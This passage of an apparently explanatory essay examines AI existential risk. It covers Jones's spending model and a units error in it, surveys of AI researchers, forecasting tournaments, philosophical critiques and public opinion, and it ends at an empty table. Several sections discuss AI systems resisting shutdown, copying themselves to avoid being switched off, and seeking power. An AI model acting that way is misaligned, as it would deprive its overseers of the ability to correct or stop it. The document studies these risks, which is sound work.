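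In the model, a representative person has income $y$ and divides it between consumption $c$ and spending $x$ on reducing a risk $\delta(x)$ that everyone dies at the end of the period. The person chooses $x$ to maximise

$$u(c) + \bigl(1-\delta(x)\bigr)\,\beta V, \qquad c + x = y,$$

where $u$ is the satisfaction from consuming now, $V$ is the value of the life ahead and $\beta$ discounts the future. At the best choice, the last dollar does as much good as safety as it would have done as consumption. If $s$ is the share of income that goes on safety, this condition becomes

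$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v.$$

Here $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and $v$ is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption, about 180 for an average American. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a risk of 1%, both of which Jones treats as low, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

For fuller results he needs a curve that links spending to risk, and he uses

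$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-ax}.$$

The risk without any spending, $\delta_0$, is 1%. Spending can remove at most a share $\varphi$ of it, which he sets at half, and $a$ governs how well spending works. He sets $a$ so that a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The danger arrives in ten years, and future generations count for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

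| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5 |

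Very effective spending lowers the best total, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the reduction in risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%, mostly because a low risk coincided with ineffective spending. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

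However, these results are inconsistent with the model's inputs. In slides from August 2025, Jones states that spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75% in the baseline case. That reduction is worth $25,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, or $56,000 if only consumption counts. The reduction therefore costs more than it is worth, yet the model's best policy is to spend more than one and a half years' GDP on it. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life, 180, in single years, so it values life ten times too highly.

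If the value of life is divided by ten, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk falls to zero. The risk and the value of life enter the solution only as a product, so the published results for a ten-year period still hold if the risk is ten times as large. At the lower value of life, the best amount is therefore 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk, and no spending is worthwhile until the risk reaches about 2.4%. The case for a very large budget then depends on the risk being roughly as high as the probabilities in the AI Impacts surveys, and the 1% that Jones offers as a conservative figure is too low to support it.

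The right amount of spending depends as much on the shape of the curve relating spending to risk as on the size of the risk. With the same correction, the simpler formula gives 0.18% of GDP at a 1% risk, or about $56 billion a year, while the full model gives zero. The simpler formula with a fixed $\eta$ is again close to logarithmic, since each doubling of spending cuts the risk by about the same amount, so the first dollars do the most good. On Jones's exponential curve, the hundredth billion dollars does almost exactly as much good as the first. The near-logarithmic curve better fits the view that AI risk is neglected, in the sense that cheap and useful work remains undone, but no data exist to choose between the two.

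Jones ends his slides by suggesting that spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. That would employ 200,000 people at $500,000 each, but most of the money would not go to analysts. He has broader measures in mind, including slowing AI development and concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research.

### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts has also asked AI researchers whether society should give AI safety research more priority than it does now. The share answering "more" or "much more" was about half in the 2016 survey (352 respondents), about 70% in 2022 (738) and 2023 (2,778), and 72% in December 2024 (1,580). The wording hardly changed across the first three surveys (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so the rise after 2016 is probably real. AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026, as *Advanced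 AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

The majority is large, but it falls short of the consensus Pillay (2024) described in TIME, where researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". More than a quarter of respondents to the latest survey did not ask for it to get higher priority. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got replies from about 10%. People at frontier labs are probably under-represented, because the labs now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

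The respondents may not have meant research on losing control of AI. Portfolio reports that 83% thought false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said it of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Only 3% of the more than 4,000 AI researchers in a different study named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can want more safety research and think extinction is a real possibility, but still worry mostly about deepfakes.

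The answers also don't show how much more respondents want. Someone who would double the field and someone who would multiply it by fifty both choose "more", and neither has to name the work that should shrink to make room. Researchers have some personal interest in the answer, since a larger budget for AI safety would mostly employ people like them. The number of safety papers at the leading conferences more than doubled in the year after the survey, which may have satisfied some of the 72%.

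### Comparisons with other dangers

80,000 Hours supports its case for more people partly by saying that far fewer work on the main AI risks than on climate change. This is true but proves little. Suppose 100,000 people work on one problem and 1,000 on another. On the logarithmic formula, one more person does equal good in either field if $k$ is a hundred times larger for the first problem, so a ratio of a hundred to one might be right. Much climate spending also goes on building things such as wind farms and flood defences, and AI risk has no close equivalent so far. The problem used for comparison may also get too much or too little attention. The world spends little on deflecting asteroids, which could mean that AI risk deserves little as well, or that both deserve more.

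Another comparison is with the danger people tolerate from other technologies. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. On current trends, the experts judged 18 of these risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said that risks at that level would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation.

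He is right about aviation, but the study counted anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so an event could qualify without killing anyone. The experts also specialise in assessing AI risk, and presumably worry about it more than most people. Even if they are right, a tolerance limit only gives a reason to lower the danger. An aviation regulator that finds an intolerable fault can ground the aircraft without first tripling the number of engineers.

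### Perhaps the risk is too small

All of this assumes that the danger is large enough to worry about. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at McGill University, and three other AI researchers, including Agüera y Arcas, dispute this assumption in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to a May 2023 public statement that called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. They think that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible but extremely unlikely, and that it should not rank with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

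They base this on how one species has driven another extinct, by taking its resources, hunting it or altering its environment. AI gets its electricity, chips and cables from people, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making all ran automatically, and robotics is advancing far more slowly than software. At each step towards such an economy, people would see the danger coming and could intervene. They argue that acting before then resembles Pascal's wager, in which the infinite loss of going to hell outweighs any doubt about God. Such reasoning would justify anything, because an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is infinite.

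The comparison with Pascal is a fair objection to multiplying a vast future by a tiny probability, but not to Jones's argument, which uses a finite loss and a probability that is not tiny. The checkpoints are a better argument, but they help only if the remedy takes less time than is left once the checkpoint can be seen coming. If learning to control a superintelligent machine takes twenty years and the last clear warning comes five years before one is built, work that starts at the warning will finish fifteen years late. Somebody also has to work out beforehand what would count as a warning. The resource argument covers only rogue AI, because a person who uses AI to design a virus does not need an automated economy. Richards and colleagues would reply that this is a danger from people and weapons, which governments should tackle with or without superintelligence.

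The remaining disagreement is about probability, and nobody has good evidence on that. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that AI Impacts' framing of its questions inflates the danger. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replied that three of four differently worded questions in 2023 gave a median of 5%, and the fourth gave 10%. That is a fair answer to the objection about wording, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since people can be consistently wrong about something that has never happened.

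A low estimate of the risk would rule out Jones's budget but not the present field. If each of about 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, a $1 billion programme pays for itself by lowering each person's risk of death by 0.00003 percentage points. If the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is one in 10,000, a hundred times below Jones's baseline, the programme would have to remove 0.3% of the risk to break even. That seems possible if useful work is still cheap. Richards and colleagues want some research on existential risk to continue, and they could accept a field of one or two thousand people but still object to one of 100,000. They also fear that concern about extinction takes attention from present harms, but that is a separate question from whether the field is too large for the risk.

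### Perhaps analysis is not what is short

Many campaigners and some policy researchers think the risk is serious but has already been analysed enough. They say analysts have proposed plenty of sensible measures, which companies and governments have failed to adopt. They argue that another report adds little if no minister reads it, and that more advocates are needed who will keep meeting officials until something changes.

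The study of 272 experts gives this view some support. When the experts assumed that reasonable and cost-effective measures were in place, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5. If they are right, 13 of the 18 risks could fall to 10% or below without any new discovery. Jones gave Gilson a reason the companies will not take such measures unprompted. Each lab reasons that the others will go ahead whatever it does, and that it may be safer than they are, so it keeps racing. Better analysis of the danger does not change that incentive, but a tax or an international agreement could.

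The logarithmic formula can express the objection. Suppose that progress on policy is $a \ln R + b \ln A$, with $R$ researchers and $A$ advocates. One more researcher adds $a/R$ and one more advocate adds $b/A$. If the two kinds of work matter equally ($a = b$) and researchers outnumber advocates by three to one, an extra advocate does three times as much good as an extra researcher. That is a reason to raise the share of advocates, but mainly in policy work, because engineers trying to make a model obey its developers don't need a minister to act first.

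But advocates need something to ask for, and experts disagree on the largest question, which is whether to slow AI down. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34% of researchers said that faster global development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% preferred slower development and 29% preferred the current pace. Most did want more safety research. Of the 18 risks in the other study, five stayed above the 10% line even with the reasonable measures in place. For those five, political will could at best help fund the search for better measures or allow more time for it.

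## Have qualified outsiders examined the arguments, and what did they conclude?

Karnofsky worried that the people best placed to refute the case for AI risk might find the subject too silly to study. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, said that hardly anyone, for or against, had examined what he called the classic arguments in detail and published the results, even though many people had chosen careers because of them. These arguments come mainly from *Superintelligence* and from the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley.

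Garfinkel examined the arguments and found weak steps. The arguments tend to rely on AI jumping from modest to overwhelming ability too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes. They also rely on thought experiments in which engineers give a badly worded goal to a machine that is already brilliant. In machine learning, however, a system picks up its abilities and goals in the same training, so developers may notice bad behaviour while the system is still weak. Even if most possible goals would be harmful, engineers may not build a machine that has one of them, just as they build aircraft that fly even though most possible arrangements of the parts would not. Garfinkel still thought the risk deserved more work.

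Most AI researchers still seem unfamiliar with these arguments. A much smaller group of outsiders, mainly forecasters and philosophers, has studied them at length. Most of them concluded that an AI catastrophe this century is unlikely, though few put the chance at zero.

### Do AI researchers know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of what AI experts know and believe about the risk. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds of the participants were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Few were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

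Respondents rated how well they knew several terms, including four from AI safety:

| Term | What it means | Know it well or fairly well | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with very different goals seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 21% | 63% |
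| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, which Field's abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it. The correct result is still striking, because this idea is the usual explanation of why a machine with a harmless goal might resist being switched off. But some respondents may have met the idea without the name, since 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

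People who knew the terms worried more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Safety researchers account for some of this difference. Judging by their average scores, only about seven of them answered these questions, and none agreed with that statement. Excluding them would raise the 15% to at most about 23%, still well below 41%.

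The relationship is weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief ($0.23^2 \approx 0.05$). The direction of causation is also unclear, because reading about AI safety may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to read about it.

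Field tested the first possibility by randomly assigning respondents to one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article on AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little to rule out chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise it more than the *Wired* article did. This is weak evidence that the arguments fail to persuade, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and they spent less than five minutes on it.

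Some respondents did have reasons for disagreeing. One objected that Aschenbrenner's kind of forecast extends a trend from a handful of data points, and that the same reasoning applied to computer chips would predict impossibly small transistors. Another thought the danger was slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons, rather than a rogue machine. Not all the sceptics dismissed the risks. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both.

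### What researchers worry about when nobody suggests an answer

In the summer of 2024, University College London (UCL) ran a much larger survey, inviting 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which respondents answered in their own words. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses and sorted the 3,718 answers to this question by hand into about 50 categories.

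Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of answers, which is the source of the widely reported 3%. Even the largest category, malicious use, had only 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. O'Donovan and colleagues counted several worries related to existential risk separately: alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and the loss of human agency (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, but the share of researchers who raised any of them is probably smaller because one answer could fall into up to three categories. Only a minority therefore worry about losing control of AI, but this concern may be about as common as concern about misuse.

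AI Impacts names extinction in its question and asks how likely it is. The median answer in 2023 was 5%, which is compatible with the UCL result. Suppose every researcher thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that criminals will cause serious harm with AI. If they all name the likelier harm, the UCL survey will record 0% for extinction and AI Impacts will report a median of 5%. In an article about the UCL results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because researchers who are concerned about extinction may still name a harm they think is likelier.

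Supplied scenarios have the opposite weakness, because they get answers from people who had never considered the scenario and may suggest that it deserves to be taken seriously. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read AI Impacts' questions and declined to take part because many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics did the same, the published median is too high.

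The UCL survey could suffer from the same problem. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The responses they analysed amount to about 4% of the invitations. AI Impacts reports a 15% response rate for its own 2023 survey and notes that the UCL team does not appear to have measured whether respondents differed from non-respondents. Neither survey can show how many respondents had studied the case for AI risk before giving an opinion.

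### Forecasters who spent months on the question

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the most thorough tests of what outsiders conclude when they examine the arguments. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events in the next year or two. Participants made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations and accurate guesses about what other participants would forecast.

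The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI specialists gave a 3% chance that it would cause extinction, and superforecasters gave 0.38%.

Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory requires, because two people who do so should move closer together once they learn each other's reasons. They think participants more likely looked for support for what they already believed, which they could do without risking embarrassment in their lifetimes. In support of this, they found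 that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried the others were.

The format may be partly to blame. Participants argued mostly through written comments and had dozens of questions to cover. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Very small probabilities are also hard to state consistently. When the institute asked members of the public how likely extinction was, the median answer was 5% if they replied in percentages and 1 in 15 million if they replied in odds. Practised forecasters are probably less sensitive to this, but nobody has shown by how much.

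The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group that discussed only AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material, held video calls and learned to summarise the other side's case well.

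The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's went from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates cited a development outside the project, the attention AI had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. So almost all of the able people who began unconvinced remained so after 80 hours of study. This is the best evidence that scepticism does not depend on ignorance of the arguments, although it comes from eleven people the organisers chose because they disagreed.

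The median sceptic thought it 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically valuable mental work, close to the worried group's 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and thought it would be hard for AI to kill everyone. The worried group reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Its median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%.

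Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps but said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views.

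Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress that AI actually made on four benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. For one of the four, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The experts were closer on AI, but they were more wrong than the superforecasters about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, where progress fell short of both groups' forecasts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' estimates of existential risk, so the results do not yet show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

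Superforecasters have since become less sceptical about the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a survey from April and May 2026, found that superforecasters and experts had both raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that can beat a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it arrives before 2100, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The respondents and questions differ from those of 2022, so these figures cannot show that anyone changed their mind about extinction. In a later survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked about catastrophes in which AI directly kills more than a tenth of the world's population. Repeating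 that question would show whether fear of catastrophe changes with expectations of progress.

The superforecasters of 2022 gave a low estimate of the risk from AI, but they still gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked participants how they would divide 100 new researchers among the various dangers to humanity. The experts did the same. The question assumed that all 100 would work on some such danger, so the answers do not show that AI risk deserves new researchers more than medicine does. They do suggest that people can think the risk is low without thinking the field already has enough researchers.

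### Economists and philosophers

Economists have recently done a lot of work on advanced AI, most of it about growth and jobs. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, from October 2025 to February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected big advances in AI by 2030 but growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with about 2.0% in standard forecasts. Experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Both sides in the adversarial collaboration on extinction had likewise expected powerful AI but disagreed about its effects.

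Few economists have tried to make their own estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Jones assumed a baseline risk of 1%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the probability into four parts and examines how much a planner should pay to reduce it to zero. It uses values chosen to reproduce the guesses of well-known AI researchers, which range from 0% for Yann LeCun to nearly 100% for Yudkowsky. It describes the task as "daunting" and makes no predictions. Economists can therefore say what follows if the risk is large, but this work provides no independent evidence that it is.

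Philosophers have done more to test individual steps in the arguments, as Garfinkel wanted. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad disputed the idea that AI systems which improve themselves will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. He argued that research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, so each round of improvement may take more effort than the one before. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow tested instrumental convergence using decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. He imagined agents with randomly chosen desires and worked out which actions they would tend to prefer. They leaned towards keeping their desires unchanged, leaving less to chance and keeping more options open. Gallow found no similar tendency to acquire resources or improve themselves, two other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded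 that his results only weakly support a prediction of catastrophe.

Neither paper shows that AI is safe. Thorstad's argument does not cover a slow loss of control, and an agent that prefers to keep its desires unchanged could still resist correction. But both papers show that qualified people can find much to dispute when they examine one step closely. Other philosophers accept that catastrophe may be improbable but deny that this is a reason to ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* answers a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the risk without estimating it, but not to Thorstad, who estimated its probability as close to zero.

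### Paying for criticism

Thorstad gave that estimate as one of the outside reviewers that Open Philanthropy recruited for its later reports, in an attempt to improve on its early investigation of AI risk. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes that investigation as informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already publicly warned about the risk. Karnofsky concluded at the time that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

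One of these reports, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, was well suited to review because it divides the case into six claims with a probability for each. By 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act with advanced abilities (65%). They will have strong incentives to do so (80%). Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but are still attractive to use (40%). Some of the systems people deploy will seek power in damaging ways (65%), this will end with humanity losing power permanently (40%), and that outcome will be an existential catastrophe (95%). Each probability assumes that the previous claims are true, so multiplying them gives the overall risk:

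$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 5\%.$$

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. In the reviews published in 2021, Thorstad gave 0.00002%, Garfinkel gave about 0.4%, and Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, gave more than 77%. The reviewers had all read the same argument, but Soares put the risk more than a million times higher than Thorstad did. Open Philanthropy later paid superforecasters to review the same report, and their median estimate was about 1%.

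With estimates that far apart, an average is of very little use to a decision-maker. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends other mathematical tools for cases where the uncertainty comes from missing facts as well as chance. If one side of a six-sided die certainly has a star, three others might have one, and two do not, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. Reporting both numbers shows how much is unknown, which a single probability would hide. Under this method, many sceptics and believers might find they agree that a catastrophe is possible but unproven.

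A prize can reach critics no funder would have thought to ask. In September 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its views on AI. The fund put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 15% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, and it would pay for a large change in either direction. FTX collapsed in November, before the closing date. The fund's staff resigned, and the fund never judged the entries.

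Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six entries, most of which argued that AI was less dangerous, or further off, than many people in the field believed. One of the two top prizes went to three authors who looked for evidence in financial markets. If investors expected AI to make them far richer within a couple of decades, or to kill them, they would see less point in saving now, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract money. Long-term rates were low after inflation, so investors apparently did not expect either. This argument holds only if investors had thought about advanced AI, and whether they had is close to the question this section is about.

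The contest shows that the field's largest funder was willing to reward people for disagreeing with it. It did not attract many outsiders, since several winners already wrote on forums where people discuss AI risk. The judges also worked for or with the funder. Such a prize rewards the criticism that judges find most persuasive, which may not be the most damaging.

### What agreement inside the field is worth

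People who work on AI risk think the danger is much greater than most of these outsiders do. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field answered a survey before a conference on existential security. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power by 2100 was 25%. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* observed that people who expect advanced AI to be very far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety, and that people who worry about AI's present harms would probably not attend such a conference.

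A toy example, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. A thousand able people study the case for AI risk. Half of those it persuades join the field, along with 1% of those it does not persuade. If the case persuades 100 people, the field gains 50 believers and 9 sceptics, and 85% of its members agree that the danger is serious. If the case persuades 600, the field gains 300 believers and 4 sceptics, and 99% agree. An argument that persuades six times as many people barely changes the level of agreement inside the field. In general, if a share $p$ of those who look are persuaded, and shares $a$ and $b$ of the persuaded and the unpersuaded join, then

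$$\text{agreement inside the field} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

When $b$ is close to zero, the result is close to 100% for almost any $p$. The useful number is $p$, the share persuaded among everyone who examined the arguments. Calculating it from a survey of the field also requires knowing how many people examined the arguments and left.

This is partly true of the tournament's experts. According to a passage from the full report, quoted in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Organisers chose the superforecasters for their record on other questions, so views on AI had less effect on who took part.

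However, outsiders also select themselves. The people most impatient with the subject never open the report or answer the survey, which makes outsiders look more sympathetic than they are. Other kinds of selection make them look less sympathetic. Superforecasters earned their title on questions about the next year or two, where expecting little change is usually right, and this habit may have led them to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. AI researchers chose to build the technology, and anyone who became convinced that it was likely to kill everyone might have quit or moved into safety. Counting only those who remained would then understate how many the argument had persuaded.

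This kind of selection happens in every science. Hardly anyone who rejects plate tectonics becomes a geologist, but geologists' agreement is still good evidence because measurements could have proved them wrong. AI risk has had fewer such tests, and the event that would settle the argument is the catastrophe everyone wants to avoid. The share of outsiders persuaded therefore matters more here than in geology, although people can reject sound arguments and accept bad ones.

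Nobody has measured that share well. Doing so would require recruiting a random sample of able people who had no opinion on AI risk, paying each of them to study it for several weeks, and including the dropouts in the final count.

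## Why do people who hear the argument set it aside?

Many people who hear the case for AI risk neither refute it nor act on it. In Field's survey of AI experts, more than three quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but few of them worked on safety. People worried about AI have proposed psychological and social explanations, but most of these rest on experiments about other topics. Researchers have tested only a few on beliefs about extinction, let alone about AI.

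### Drowning birds and flood insurance

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) put much of the blame on scope neglect, which means responding to the kind of problem and ignoring its size. In one experiment he describes, researchers asked people how much extra tax they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People may picture a single exhausted bird and base the amount on that image. Something similar happens with human deaths. When researchers in another study raised the stated death rate from chlorinated water about 600-fold, the amount people would pay to avoid the risk rose only fourfold.

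He also blamed availability, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. People on flood plains turn down heavily subsidised flood insurance, and seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Nobody remembers a human extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord partly attributes the world's neglect of existential risk to the same two biases. When Yudkowsky and Ord wrote, pandemics and nuclear weapons had already killed people on a smaller scale, but a loss of control over AI had no such precedent.

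The experiments on birds and floods were not about extinction or AI, so applying them to AI risk is an extrapolation. Some people probably answered the bird question as a request for a donation, but a scientist choosing a research topic is making a different kind of decision. Availability is also hard to distinguish from a reasonable demand for evidence. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, not long theoretical arguments, and either could explain this.

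### Do people care about extinction?

The best direct evidence comes from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), which reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The questions were about extinction from any cause. The median American thought the world spends 2% of its income on preventing extinction and wanted it to spend 11%. In the same study, 92% thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk.

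The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. But when Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, the median answers were 30% and 40%.

The 5% figure is unreliable because people's estimates depend on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people give far lower estimates when they answer in odds. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes an older survey whose lowest option was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". In another survey, only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within a hundred years.

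How much priority people give extinction risk also depends on how they are asked. In the first study, 63% of the Americans agreed that reducing it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But 71% of them said the risk would have to be higher than their own estimate to be the top priority. At least a third must therefore have given both answers, which are inconsistent.

Another sample of Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. Its rankings varied more than random placement would produce, so many people must have put it near the top and many near the bottom.

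People express more support for reducing extinction risk when a question doesn't force them to choose between issues. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans how important it was to fund work against extinction compared with other areas of government, such as education and healthcare. On average, they favoured work against extinction. On AI, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024.

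The general public, at least, does therefore care about extinction. People want to spend much more on preventing it, but many would put hospitals and schools first. Someone who counts only people alive today could reasonably agree. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people over a century amounts to 400 million expected deaths, or 4 million a year, while about 60 million people die each year from all causes. Bostrom argues for the opposite ranking by counting future people, and Coleman and colleagues did not closely examine how their participants weighed future people against present ones.

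Two experiments tested whether reasoning could change people's priorities. In one, some participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people, so that the scale of extinction would stand out. In the other, some took a 10–15 minute lesson in expected value, which means multiplying how bad an outcome is by how likely it is. Participants then scored extinction prevention against five everyday issues, from −3 (strongly prefer the everyday issue) to +3 (strongly prefer preventing extinction).

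| Experiment | Measure | Control group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|---|
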